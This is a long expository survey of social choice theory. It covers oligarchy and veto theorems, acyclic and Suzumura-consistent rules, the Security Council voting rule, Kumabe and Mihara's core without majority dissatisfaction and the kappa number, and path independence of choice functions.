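All of G prefers x to w, so the group does too. By independence the group still prefers y to x, so by transitivity it prefers y to w. But the only voters who prefer y to w are the members of G who do not prefer x to y, and everyone else prefers w to y. If there are no such members, this violates weak Pareto. If there are some, they have prevailed against everyone else on one pair, so by expansion they are decisive, although they form a smaller coalition than G. Both cases are impossible, so every member of G can block.

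There cannot be two oligarchies, because one of them would have a member outside the other. If that member preferred y to x while everyone in the other oligarchy preferred x to y, the other oligarchy would impose x over y and the member would block it.

Arrow's proof no longer works at the step showing that either a coalition or its complement is decisive. With two oligarchs, neither one oligarch alone nor the coalition of everyone else is decisive. If one oligarch ranks C, A, B and everyone else ranks B, C, A, the group ties A with B and B with C but prefers C to A. Its ties are therefore not transitive, as in the earlier example of unanimity with two voters. A full ranking requires transitive ties, so it allows only one oligarch, who is Arrow's dictator.

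Blair and Pollak prove in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that Arrow's result still holds when group preferences only have to be semiorders, a slightly weaker demand than a full ranking. A semiorder is a preference that ignores small differences, like the coffee drinker's preference about sugar. Each option has a score, and x is better than y if x's score exceeds y's by more than a fixed amount t.

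Suppose the group prefers one option to another exactly when its score is higher by more than t. Then there cannot be two oligarchs, as an example with four options shows. One oligarch ranks the options C, D, A, B, and everyone else ranks them A, B, C, D. The group prefers A to B and C to D, and all other pairs tie because the oligarchs disagree on them. The combined scores of A and C therefore exceed those of B and D by more than 2t. So A's score must exceed D's by more than t, or C's must exceed B's by more than t, but both of those pairs tie.

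### Equality and indecision

The theorem does not limit the size of the oligarchy. If a rule treats all voters alike, the oligarchy has to be the whole electorate. Sen proved in 1970 that adding the strong Pareto principle then determines the rule completely. Under this principle, the group prefers x to y whenever somebody does and nobody prefers y, and ties them if everyone is indifferent. The resulting rule is called the Pareto extension rule, and it also ties x and y whenever some voters prefer x and others prefer y.

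Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power and settling comparisons. Suppose each oligarch is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others. Two oligarchs then agree on half of all pairs on average, five on one pair in 16, and fifteen on one pair in 16,384. Voters outside the oligarchy can influence a comparison only if at least one oligarch is indifferent and no two oligarchs disagree.

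Weymark's own theorem concerns groups that leave some pairs of options unranked. Strict preference doesn't distinguish a tie from a failure to compare, but weak preference, the relation "at least as good as", does. Weymark keeps this relation transitive but doesn't require it to cover every pair. The proof changes in one place. Even if the group found y only at least as good as x, preferring x to w would still commit it to preferring y to w, which gives the same contradiction. So if an oligarch prefers x to y, the group cannot find y at least as good as x, and if two oligarchs have opposite preferences over a pair, the group leaves it unranked.

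The change makes little difference when choosing an option. As Weymark notes, if no voter is indifferent between any two options, the same oligarchy produces the same maximal elements under either version.

Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, classifies all the rules that this approach allows and finds that an oligarchy can have a complicated internal structure, so knowing its members is not enough to know how the rule works. In one example with three voters, voters 1 and 2 decide whenever they agree. If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone. But if voter 1 is indifferent, voter 2 needs the support of voter 3, unless voter 3 is indifferent too.

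Weakening independence as well does not remove the blocking power. Under the weaker condition, when voters change their minds about other options, a strict group preference between x and y may become a tie but may not reverse. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) shows that with four or more options and transitive group preferences, weak Pareto still implies a set of voters who each have a veto. When all of these voters prefer x to y, the group as a whole ranks x at least as high as y.

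### Acyclic preference and the single vetoer

If group preference only has to be acyclic, the proof fails at its first step, because a coalition can prevail on a pair without being decisive, as in the earlier seven-voter rule. Theorems about acyclic rules therefore often add other conditions. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb used neutrality and monotonicity in 1977:

*If there are at least as many options as voters, every acyclic rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, independence, neutrality and monotonicity has a vetoer, a voter whose preference for x over y always prevents the group from preferring y to x.*

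Suppose nobody is a vetoer. Then for each voter there is some profile on which the group overrules that voter on some pair. By monotonicity the group still does so if everyone else opposes that voter, and by neutrality this holds on every pair. With n voters, arrange n options in a circle and assign each voter one step from an option to the next. Let each voter rank the options in order around the circle, starting just after the assigned step. Then everyone except the voter assigned to a step prefers the option before it to the option after it, so the group does too, and its preference is a cycle.

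For majority-type rules, the result follows from Nakamura's theorem. If none of the n voters has a veto, the Nakamura number is at most n, so an agenda of n or more options can produce a cycle. With fewer than n options, a rule that requires n − 1 votes avoids both cycles and vetoes.

Donald Brown's 1975 theorem concerns the collegium, the set of voters who belong to every decisive coalition. Ferejohn and Fishburn (1977), in *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures*, show that for acyclic majority-type rules that satisfy weak Pareto, the collegium is certain to be nonempty exactly when there are at least as many options as voters.

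Members of the collegium are veto players under a majority-type rule, but they may not be under other rules. In the seven-voter rule, only the whole electorate is decisive, so all seven voters belong to the collegium. Yet none of them has a veto, because any five can overrule the other two.

### How responsive a rule can be

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein had proved in 1972, without assuming neutrality, that some voter must have a veto. They added positive responsiveness, which requires the group to prefer x if x and y tie and some voter then moves towards x while nobody moves towards y. As stated in Ferejohn and Grether's *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977), the result is that acyclicity, weak Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness together imply that some voter has a veto over every pair.

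Positive responsiveness is demanding because it requires a tie to break when a single voter changes sides. In a committee of five with a quota of four, x and y tie when two members prefer x and three prefer y. If one of the three switches to x, the options still tie, so the rule violates the condition. But because the rule allows so many ties, its Nakamura number is 5, which guarantees that at least one of four options is unbeaten.

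Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, shows that a much weaker condition is enough to guarantee a vetoer. With three or more options, there must be a vetoer even if roughly one third of all voters have to reverse their preferences to break a tie. With many options, that number can rise to all but two of the voters.

Quota rules show that the "one third" in Duggan's theorem is close to the limit for three options. With thirty voters, the lowest quota that prevents cycles is 21. If ten voters prefer x to y and twenty prefer y to x, the two options tie, and x needs eleven more voters to win. This rule has no vetoer, which is consistent with the theorem only because slightly more than a third of the voters may have to change sides to break a tie.

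### When vetoes cover only some pairs

Without neutrality, a voter can have a veto over some pairs of options but not others. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, assume only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They prove that when there are more options than voters, some voter can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. The share of pairs that a single voter can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

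To see why the limit holds, go through the n voters in turn, and for each voter i look for two unused options, aᵢ and bᵢ, such that the group sometimes prefers aᵢ to bᵢ although i prefers bᵢ to aᵢ. Suppose the search succeeds for every voter. On each of these pairs, give the voters the preferences with which the group overrules voter i. Also let everyone prefer b₁ to a₂, b₂ to a₃ and so on, and finally bₙ to a₁. No voter's preferences form a cycle, because voter i prefers bᵢ to aᵢ. But the group has a cycle, because it prefers a₁ to b₁, b₁ to a₂, a₂ to b₂, and so on back to a₁.

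Under an acyclic rule, the search must therefore fail for some voter. By then it has used at most 2(n − 1) options, and this voter can veto every comparison among the rest. With five voters and 100 options, the veto covers comparisons among at least 92 options, or about 85% of all pairs. With 1,000 options, it covers more than 98% of pairs.

The same kind of cycle produces Sen's liberal paradox of 1970. Suppose one person has the right to decide between A and B, and another has the right to decide between C and D. The first ranks D, A, B, C, and the second ranks B, C, D, A. Everyone else also prefers B to C and D to A. The first person's right puts A above B, the second's puts C above D, and weak Pareto puts B above C and D above A. These preferences form a cycle, so individual rights can conflict with unanimity even when only two people have them and each decides a single pair.

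Ferejohn and Fishburn give a test that covers all these cases. It works like the earlier test with winning pairs of coalitions, except that each ordered pair of options has its own list of winning pairs. The rule is acyclic exactly when, for every cycle and every choice of one winning pair per step, some voter would need preferences that no ranking allows.

Banks (1995), in *Acyclic social choice from finite sets*, starts from the published 1979 version of this result and derives further characterizations in the spirit of Nakamura's theorem. Sen's paradox and the theorems of Brown and of Blau and Deb follow as corollaries. These results add different assumptions, but they all depend on whether winning divisions can form a cycle.

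### The Security Council

For majority-type rules, Ferejohn and Fishburn's conditions become simple statements about winning coalitions. With at least three options, they are as follows:

- Group preference is acyclic if no collection of winning coalitions, up to the number of options, lacks a common member.
- It is transitive if the overlap of any two winning coalitions is also winning.
- It is negatively transitive if any two losing coalitions together still lose.

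Under the second condition, the voters who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves, and they are the oligarchy. The third condition implies a dictator, because if no single voter could win alone, combining voters one at a time would never produce a winning coalition, and even the whole electorate would lose.

The United Nations Security Council meets the first condition but not the second. A decision takes nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members, if everyone votes for or against. The permanent members belong to every winning coalition, so no profile produces a cycle. But two winning coalitions may share only those five, who are four votes short. Consider these rankings:

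- The five permanent members: A, B, C
- Four elected members: C, A, B
- Four other elected members: B, C, A
- The remaining two: C, B, A

A beats B with nine votes, and B beats C with nine. A does not beat C, because only the five permanent members prefer A to C. C does not beat A either, because its ten supporters include no permanent member. A is therefore unbeaten. But a single pass through C, A and B in that order ends with B, which A beats, as in the earlier committee with an absent member.

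The permanent members are therefore not an oligarchy in Gibbard's sense, because they can block a decision but cannot impose one. The table compares the Council's rule with some alternatives for fifteen members and three or more options. There are 32,768 possible coalitions, counting the empty one.

| A decision needs | Winning coalitions | Members with a veto | Strongest condition guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
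| Any nine members | 9,949 | None | Asymmetry |
| Nine members, including the permanent five | 848 | 5 | Acyclicity |
| The permanent five | 1,024 | 5 | Transitivity |
| All fifteen members | 1 | 15 | Transitivity |
| One particular member | 16,384 | 1 | Full ranking |

Unanimity passes the test for transitivity because its only winning coalition is the whole Council. It gives every member the same power, but any one of them can block a change. Letting the permanent five decide alone is also transitive and allows more decisions than the present rule does, but it leaves the ten elected members with no say when the five agree.

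### Suzumura consistency

Acyclicity rules out only cycles of strict preference, so it allows x to tie with y and y to tie with z even when z is better than x. Someone who swapped z for y and then y for x, accepting each as an equal trade, would end up with something worse than they started with. In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition that excludes this. It requires that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is not better than the first.

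Suzumura consistency is weaker than transitivity of the relation "at least as good as" and stronger than acyclicity. It can differ from transitivity only when the group leaves some pairs unranked. In *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023) argue that it is more natural than transitivity in such cases. If x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, it seems acceptable to leave x and z unranked as long as z is not better than x.

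Replacing acyclicity and completeness with this condition does not avoid Blau and Deb's result when there are at least as many options as voters. Suppose the group has a strict preference on at least one profile, and its weak preference satisfies independence, neutrality and monotonicity. Then there is a voter whose preference for x over y always prevents the group from finding y at least as good as x. This is a stronger veto than Blau and Deb's, which still permits a tie.

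The proof again puts the options in a circle with one opponent for each step. If no voter had this veto, the group would find each option at least as good as the next around the circle. Suzumura consistency then requires every step to be a tie, so a single dissenter always produces a tie. Suppose the group strictly prefers x to y on some profile. We can arrange the voters' rankings of the other options to connect y back to x through steps on which voter 1 is the only dissenter. Those steps are all ties, so together with the strict preference for x over y they form a cycle that Suzumura consistency rules out.

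Bossert and colleagues give a rule that avoids the veto when there are fewer options than voters. It ranks x at least as good as y when all voters, or all but one, strictly prefer x to y, and it leaves most other pairs unranked. In a committee of five choosing among four options, four votes are therefore enough, as under the quota rules.

When there are infinitely many voters, a rule built from a free ultrafilter also avoids the impossibility. But if there are infinitely many options too, the impossibility returns once the rule must satisfy weak Pareto and deny this kind of veto to all coalitions below some fixed share of the electorate.

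### Whether a veto is acceptable

In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) calls the oligarchies he discovered "vastly unsatisfactory". He named them after the *liberum veto*, which let any member of the old Polish parliament stop its proceedings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes requiring only strict preference to be transitive as an unpromising way out of Arrow's theorem.

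However, some groups want vetoes. Partners in a joint venture may refuse to join unless they can stop decisions that would harm them, and unanimity gives each of them the same protection. The objection to unanimity is that it leaves too much undecided, but this matters less when the members usually agree or can accept the result of a deadlock.

A tie does not settle what the group should do. Under a neutral rule, a vetoer can block a move from x to y and also from y to x. But if the group keeps the status quo whenever options tie, a vetoer who likes the status quo gets their way, while one who wants a change needs other people's support. The same veto is then worth much more to some members than to others. A group that wants to protect its members against change without entrenching every past decision could instead make it easier to return to the status quo than to leave it, as in the earlier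 committee with different quotas.

The veto theorems matter most for small committees with many options. In an election with 1,000 voters and five candidates, a quota of 801 guarantees an unbeaten candidate and gives no individual a veto, but any 200 voters can still prevent one candidate from beating another. Blau and Deb's argument shows that this is unavoidable under their conditions. If the voters are divided into five blocs of 200 and each bloc votes as one person, at least one bloc must have a veto over the five candidates. If the rule also treats voters alike, every other group of 200 must have a veto too. A blocking minority of a fifth is easier to defend than a single vetoer, but it can still stop a candidate from beating another by 799 votes to 201.

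A rule's consistency is also a poor guide to whether a group will keep it. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies which voting rules are "self-maintaining", which roughly means that they survive when the group uses them to decide whether to replace them. Under certain assumptions about how voters judge the alternatives, three kinds of rule are self-maintaining: dictatorship, majority rule among three fixed voters, and a rule in which one voter has a veto but needs the support of a partner from a given set. The last, which resembles a small Security Council, never produces a cycle, but it is not transitive if there are at least two possible partners. Majority rule among three voters, however, can produce Condorcet's cycle.

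## Testing a single agenda when individual preferences may contain cycles

Nakamura's theorem doesn't require voters to have rankings, but it does require their preferences to be acyclic, and a sensible person's preferences may not be. Someone choosing a flat might prefer A to B for its rent, B to C for its location and C to A for its size, yet prefer D to all three. As long as D is available, the cycle doesn't affect what this person should choose. In 2011, Kumabe and Mihara therefore proposed dropping acyclicity and assuming only that preferences are asymmetric and that each voter has a maximal element on the agenda at hand.

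### Preferences reported before or after the agenda is known

In Arrow's account, people first report their preferences over everything that might come up. The group then derives a rule for choosing from any agenda, and only later faces a particular one. The new assumption does not suit this order. The flat-hunter has a maximal element on {A, B, C, D} but not on {A, B, C}, so a planner who collects preferences first may find that the rule selects nothing from some agendas.

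Kumabe and Mihara reverse the order, which they suggest may be closer to how groups actually decide. The planner announces the agenda, the voters then work out and report their preferences among those options, and the planner chooses.

Testing a single agenda also allows for preferences that depend on which alternatives are available. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies choices that may need several rankings to explain. A member of a hiring committee might prefer Smith to Jones when they are the only candidates, but prefer Jones once a third candidate has drawn attention to teaching. No single preference relation covers both cases, but a member who already knows the shortlist only has to report the preferences that apply to it.

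The reversed order, in which voters report preferences only after the agenda is fixed, also fits Arrow's remark that a society can observe preferences among available options but not among unavailable ones. The remark is an incomplete argument for his independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Hansson, notes that the condition covers every possible agenda, while the remark seems to concern only one given set of available options. One set is enough for testing a single agenda, and under the reversed order the planner needs no information about options outside it.

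### Rejecting an option without agreeing on a replacement

A voter is dissatisfied with x if they prefer some other option on the agenda to x. An option is outside the core if all members of some winning coalition prefer the same replacement. Kumabe and Mihara define a stricter set, the *core without majority dissatisfaction*, which excludes every option that leaves all members of some winning coalition dissatisfied, even if they prefer different replacements. Despite the name, the winning coalition need not be a majority.

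A planner can find this set by asking each voter only one yes-or-no question about each option, which is whether anything on the agenda is better. The planner rejects the option if the voters who say yes include a winning coalition.

The stricter set always lies inside the core, because if y beats x, the coalition that prefers y is dissatisfied with x. It depends only on which options are maximal for each voter. And each of its members is maximal for somebody, since otherwise the whole electorate would be dissatisfied with it. The core lacks both of these last properties, as an example with three voters and majority rule shows. The agenda is a, b, c, d, e, and the voters have only these preferences:

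- Voter 1 prefers a to d, and e to both b and c.
- Voter 2 prefers b to d, and e to both a and c.
- Voter 3 prefers c to d, and e to both a and b.

| Option | Voter 1 prefers | Voter 2 prefers | Voter 3 prefers | In the core | In the stricter set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Nothing | e | e | No | No |
| b | e | Nothing | e | No | No |
| c | e | e | Nothing | No | No |
| d | a | b | c | Yes | No |
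| e | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

The core is {d, e}, and the stricter set is {e}. Option d is not maximal for anyone, but it stays in the core because its three opponents each prefer a different option.

The second example is the earlier one in which d is alone in the core. The full preferences are:

- Voter 1 prefers a to b, b to c, and a to d.
- Voter 2 prefers b to c, c to a, and b to d.
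- Voter 3 prefers c to a, a to b, and c to d.

Voter 1's only maximal element is a, voter 2's is b and voter 3's is c. The core is {d}, so it contains no voter's maximal element. The stricter set is empty because two voters are dissatisfied with each of a, b and c, and all three are dissatisfied with d.

An option that is maximal for one voter can also fall outside the stricter set. Suppose the first example has two copies of each voter and a seventh voter who is indifferent among all the options. Option d is now maximal for the seventh voter and remains in the core, but it is still outside the stricter set because the other six voters are dissatisfied with it.

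### The theorem and its proof

Since the stricter set can be empty when the core is not, one might expect it to need smaller agendas. Kumabe and Mihara prove that it doesn't:

*The core without majority dissatisfaction is nonempty for every profile in which each voter has a maximal element on the agenda if and only if the agenda has fewer options than the Nakamura number. The same is true of the core.*

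Suppose the stricter set is empty on some profile. Then for each option x there is a winning coalition whose members are all dissatisfied with x. Take one such coalition for each option. These coalitions have no member in common, because a voter in all of them would be dissatisfied with every option and so have no maximal element. There is at most one coalition per option, so the agenda must have at least as many options as the Nakamura number. On any smaller agenda, the stricter set is therefore nonempty, and so is the core, which contains it.

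For the converse, suppose the Nakamura number is finite and the agenda has at least that many options. In the failing profile from Nakamura's theorem, every voter's ranking has a top option, but every option on the agenda loses to another, so the core and the stricter set are both empty.

For quota rules, the first half of the proof is a counting argument. If any q of n voters can decide, an option belongs to the stricter set when at least n − q + 1 voters find it maximal. In a body of fifty with a quota of 38, that is thirteen voters. With four options, at least one must be maximal for thirteen or more voters, because if each were maximal for at most twelve, the four would cover only 48 voters. With five options, each could be maximal for only ten voters, which would leave the stricter set empty.

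On a finite agenda, then, the limit is the same whether voters have strict rankings, acyclic preferences or only a maximal element.

Nakamura's own argument is longer because it requires finding a cycle and then a voter who would hold every preference in it. Here the contradiction follows directly from a voter who is dissatisfied with every alternative. A voter's preferences may contain cycles, but no cycle can include any of that voter's maximal elements.

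The weaker assumption can fail when an option is removed from the agenda. Suppose every member of a committee that decides by unanimity has the flat-hunter's preferences. The committee's Nakamura number is infinite, and D is unbeaten. If D becomes unavailable, all the members prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so every remaining option is beaten unanimously. A guarantee for one finite agenda carries over to every smaller one if preferences are acyclic. Otherwise, the committee has to check that the voters also have a maximal element on the new agenda.

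Allowing individuals to have cyclic preferences doesn't help a group that needs a full ranking. A rule that accepts cyclic preferences must still accept every profile of rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to those profiles. Miller and Rachmilevitch (2012), in *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem*, drop the consistency requirement for the group as well. They require only that the group's preference become more rational, on a scale they define, when the individuals' preferences do. Even this weaker requirement conflicts with Arrow's other conditions. *On the Arrow property* (2001) extends the impossibility to people whose choices do not come from rankings.

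*Limits on Power and Rationality* reaches a more favourable result by replacing preferences with choice functions, which record what someone selects from each set of options. The condition imposed on these functions is loose enough to allow for inattention and other psychological constraints. A rule that assigns a decider to each choice then meets Arrow's requirements, but dividing decisions among several deciders is very different from voting on them.

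### Infinite agendas

Nakamura's theorem excludes infinite agendas because acyclic preferences may have no maximal element on an infinite set. The new theorem assumes that every voter has a maximal element, and its proof uses the number of options only to compare it with the Nakamura number. It therefore also covers infinite agendas.

We now have to distinguish between infinite sizes in the comparison. Under the earlier rule that a coalition wins if it lacks only finitely many voters, any finite number of winning coalitions have a member in common. But if we number the voters 0, 1, 2 and so on, the coalitions "everyone except voter 0", "everyone except voter 1" and so on have no common member. The Nakamura number is therefore countably infinite, the size of the set of whole numbers. Every finite agenda is safe, but an infinite agenda x₀, x₁, x₂, … is not. Suppose each voter k's only preferences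 are for xⱼ₊₁ over xⱼ, for every j except k. Then xₖ is maximal for voter k, so every voter has a maximal element. But each option loses to the next, because all voters except one prefer the next option.

Kumabe and Mihara give an example in which an infinite agenda can have a nonempty core. The voters are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, and a coalition wins if the set of voters outside it is countable, meaning that they are finite in number or can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Countably many winning coalitions together leave out only countably many voters, so some voters belong to all of them. The Nakamura number is therefore uncountable. The options are the rational numbers from 0 to 1, which are countable. If each voter has a maximal element among them, for example because the voter's utility has finitely many peaks, all at rational numbers, then both the core and the stricter set are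 nonempty.

This follows from the counting argument for quota rules. There are uncountably many voters and only countably many options, so some option must be maximal for uncountably many voters. The voters dissatisfied with it then cannot form a winning coalition. If the agenda contained every real number from 0 to 1, each voter could have a different favourite. Then all but one voter would be dissatisfied with any given option, and the stricter set would be empty.

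No individual has a veto under this rule, but any uncountable set of voters can block a change, however small its share of the electorate. If a rule does give someone a veto, its Nakamura number is treated as larger than any infinite size, so every agenda is safe.

### The kappa number

With infinitely many options, it may be hard to tell whether the dissatisfied voters form a winning coalition. Kumabe and Mihara illustrate this with a program that helps doctors select treatments. The options are treatments, and the "voters" are infinitely many criteria, such as age, blood pressure or a test result. The program can compute which of two treatments is better by any one criterion.

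To find the criteria by which some other treatment is better than a given one, the program searches for better treatments and lists each criterion for which it finds one. If it has found none for some criterion, it may not be able to tell whether it will find one later. The program can therefore list these criteria, but it may not be able to decide whether a given criterion belongs on the list. If no program can decide this for every criterion, a voting rule that classifies only coalitions with decidable membership as winning or losing does not classify this set.

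The solution is to let the rule classify more sets of voters than the planner can identify exactly. The kappa number then replaces the Nakamura number as the right limit for the stricter set. It is defined using collections of winning sets, where each set is covered by identifiable coalitions and no voter belongs to all the covered areas. Each choice of winning sets and covers gives two counts, the number of winning sets and the largest number of coalitions used to cover any one of them. The kappa number is the smallest possible value of the larger count. The stricter set is nonempty for every profile with maximal elements exactly when the agenda has fewer options than this number.

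In the extended setting, the core can be guaranteed to be nonempty on an infinite agenda where the stricter set is not. Let the voters again be the real numbers from 0 to 1. A set of voters wins if it is dense, meaning it has a member between any two points, but the planner can identify only coalitions that are finite or contain all but finitely many voters. The rational numbers and the numbers that differ from √2 by a rational are both dense, so both sets win. They have no common member, and each is a union of countably many single-voter coalitions. The kappa number is countably infinite, while the Nakamura number of the identifiable winning coalitions is uncountable.

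A countably infinite agenda is therefore safe for the core but not for the stricter set. Suppose each rational voter prefers a different replacement for x. Together, these voters form a winning set, so x is not in the stricter set. But only one voter supports each replacement, so none of them beats x.

The two guarantees still coincide on finite agendas. The kappa number equals the Nakamura number when the planner can identify every set that the rule classifies, so a committee with a list of members and a shortlist of alternatives never needs the kappa number.

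### Whether a coalition must agree before it blocks

The stricter set lets a coalition reject an option without having anything to put in its place. This is questionable when the group must live with a single outcome. Suppose five voters decide by majority and have these rankings:

- Voters 1 and 2: A, C, B
- Voters 3 and 4: B, C, A
- Voter 5: C, A, B

C beats A and B by three votes to two, so it is the only option in the core. Yet four voters are dissatisfied with C, and they disagree about what should replace it. If the group chooses A instead, voters 3 and 4 get their worst option. The stricter set excludes A and B too, since three voters are dissatisfied with each, so it is empty.

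Kumabe and Mihara concede that their way of blocking may lack strong support, especially if each option is a complete description of what happens to society. They argue that the core sometimes contains too many options, and a group may then want to remove some even on weak grounds. This defence works for agendas with fewer options than the Nakamura number, because the theorem then guarantees that at least one option remains. In the example with five voters, the agenda has three options and the Nakamura number is 3, so the group has no such guarantee. It would do better to find the core first and use the stricter set only to narrow it down, keeping the whole core if the stricter set is empty.

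Kumabe and Mihara also describe a setting in which disagreement about the replacement matters less. Three experts are choosing the best economics articles of 2010. Expert 1 prefers article y to x, and expert 2 prefers article z to x. Because the experts can have different articles, the coalition of experts 1 and 2 has a feasible alternative that both prefer to everyone reading x. They can read y and z while the third expert reads x. This alternative doesn't exist for a public good such as a bridge. Kumabe and Mihara accept that their argument is weaker in that case, but think it keeps some force because real procedures often collect only incomplete information about preferences.

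A group that can select several options may need only a few to satisfy a majority in this sense. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, prove that every election has a set of at most five candidates such that no majority prefers any one outsider to all of them. The previous bound was six. Five are enough even in an election with a hundred candidates. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) states the condition for strict rankings as fewer than half of the voters preferring any given outsider to every member of the set. More than half therefore prefer at least one member to that outsider, though not necessarily the same member. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, two candidates are enough, because if the group selects A and B, only the voter who ranks C first prefers C to both.

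## Choosing from each agenda, and choosing when every option is beaten

Arrow required a group to rank its options, but most groups only need to choose from them. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as a being separate from its members. He saw no reason why a group's preferences should be as consistent as we expect a person's to be.

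In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow replied that consistency has a practical use for groups because it makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a group that first chooses from small batches and then chooses among the winners. If the votes form Condorcet's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whoever draws up the batches can decide the result. If the batches are {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote. If the batches are {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final vote.

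Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave exact forms to the idea of path independence, which Arrow did not develop. A choice function c assigns to each agenda S a set c(S) of one or more options that the group chooses from S. The function is path independent if c(S ∪ T) = c(c(S) ∪ T) for any agendas S and T, which means that narrowing down part of an agenda first never changes the outcome.

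This requires less than a ranking. Suppose a group with a transitive strict preference chooses the unbeaten options from each finite agenda S. If y in S beats x, then either y is unbeaten in S or some unbeaten option z in S beats y. In the second case, z also beats x by transitivity. Narrowing S to its unbeaten options therefore always leaves at least one option that beats x.

An acyclic preference does not guarantee that the final choice is independent of the order in which options are compared. In the earlier committee with an absent member, A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, so the choice from all three is A. But if the committee first compares A with B, it drops B, the only option that beats C, and is left with a tie between A and C. Arrow's reply therefore supports transitive strict preference but not transitive ties, which his theorem also needs.

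### Consistency from one agenda to another

Path independence is one of several conditions that relate choices from different agendas. The others split it, and the consistency of a ranking, into smaller parts:

- Contraction consistency: an option chosen from an agenda is also chosen from every smaller agenda that contains it.
- Expansion consistency: an option chosen from each of two agendas is also chosen from the two combined.
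- Aizerman's condition: removing options that the group did not choose never adds anything to the choice.
- Strong expansion: if the choice from a large agenda includes any option from a smaller one, it includes everything chosen from the smaller one.

Kretz and Puppe collect the known results on what each combination amounts to when agendas are finite.

| Conditions met | What the group chooses |
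|---|---|
| Contraction and strong expansion | The top options of a ranking with ties |
| Contraction, expansion and Aizerman | The unbeaten options of a transitive strict preference |
| Contraction and expansion | The unbeaten options of an acyclic preference |
| Contraction and Aizerman (path independence) | Every option that tops at least one of several fixed strict rankings |
| Contraction alone | The top option of some fixed strict ranking, and possibly others |

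The result in the row for contraction and expansion has a short proof. By contraction, an option chosen from an agenda is also chosen from every pair it forms with another option there. By expansion, an option chosen from all those pairs is chosen from the whole agenda. Choices from pairs therefore determine all the others. They define a preference in which y beats x when the group chooses only y from {x, y}. This preference is acyclic because the group chooses something from every agenda.

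Path independence doesn't require the choices to come from a single preference. Suppose a group chooses every available option that comes top in at least one of the rankings a > b > c and c > b > a. It chooses both options from any pair, so no option beats another, yet from all three it chooses only a and c. These choices are path independent, but they violate expansion consistency because the group chooses b from {a, b} and from {b, c} but not from {a, b, c}.

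### The Borda count and two kinds of independence

Arrow's original independence condition requires the choice from an agenda to depend only on how voters rank the options on it. When the group chooses according to a ranking, this is equivalent to the pairwise condition. The two conditions are no longer equivalent when choices from pairs don't determine choices from larger agendas, as Kretz and Puppe show with the Borda count.

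Seven voters submit these rankings:

- Two voters: x, y, z
- Two voters: z, x, y
- Three voters: y, z, x

With two points for first place and one for second, y has 8 points, z has 7 and x has 6, so the group chooses y. If z withdraws and the group counts again, x beats y by four votes to three. The group chooses y from x, y and z but not from x and y alone, which violates contraction consistency. This change doesn't violate Arrow's choice condition, because each count uses only the rankings of the options on that agenda.

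If the group instead keeps the order from the first count, as in the earlier example of the dead candidate, it also chooses y from {x, y}. Suppose the last three voters then change their ranking to y, x, z. No voter has reversed the order of x and y, but x rises to 9 points while y stays at 8, so the group now chooses x from {x, y}. Counting once is consistent across agendas but violates both versions of independence.

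Changing the points does not help. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, cite an example by Peter Fishburn that defeats every points system in which a higher place always earns more:

- Three voters: y, x, z
- Two voters: x, z, y
- One voter: x, y, z
- One voter: z, y, x

Options x and y each have three first places, but x has three second places and y has only two, so x finishes ahead of y under any such system. It also finishes ahead of z. But if z is removed, y beats x by four votes to three.

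### Vetoes without a group preference

The oligarchies found earlier remain even without a group preference. In 1976 Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Kotaro Suzumura showed that path independence, combined with Arrow's other conditions stated for choices, gives some voter a veto.

Path independence makes choices from pairs transitive. Suppose the group chooses only x from {x, y} and only y from {y, z}. If it first narrows {y, z} to y, its choice from {x, y, z} is the same as its choice from {x, y}, which is x. If it first narrows {x, y} to x, its choice from {x, y, z} is the same as its choice from {x, z}. Path independence requires both routes to give the same result, so the group chooses only x from {x, z}. Gibbard's oligarchy theorem then applies to choices from pairs, so the group can't reject x in favour of y if any member of the oligarchy prefers x to y.

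Contraction consistency alone still rules out cycles among pairs. If every option in a set loses to another option in the set in a pairwise choice, the group cannot choose any of them from the whole set without violating contraction consistency. The theorems on acyclic rules therefore also apply, including Blair and Pollak's result that with many more options than voters, some voter can veto most pairwise decisions.

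Kretz and Puppe change the problem in two ways. Voters submit choice functions instead of rankings, and these must satisfy the same consistency conditions as the group's. Their independence condition is also stronger than Arrow's, because whether the group chooses x from an agenda may depend only on which voters would choose x from it. They also require that extra support for x never hurts it, and that the group follow a choice function on which all voters agree. The results then depend on which consistency conditions remain:

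| Consistency required of voters and group | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Contraction and expansion, or anything stronger | Dictatorship |
| Expansion alone, with at least four options | One voter decides on every agenda except the full set of options |
| Path independence | Oligarchy: the group chooses whatever any oligarch chooses |
| None, with voters and options treated alike | Quota rules with a low enough quota |

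In the second row, the group's choice from the full set must include everything the near-dictator chooses, but it may include other options.

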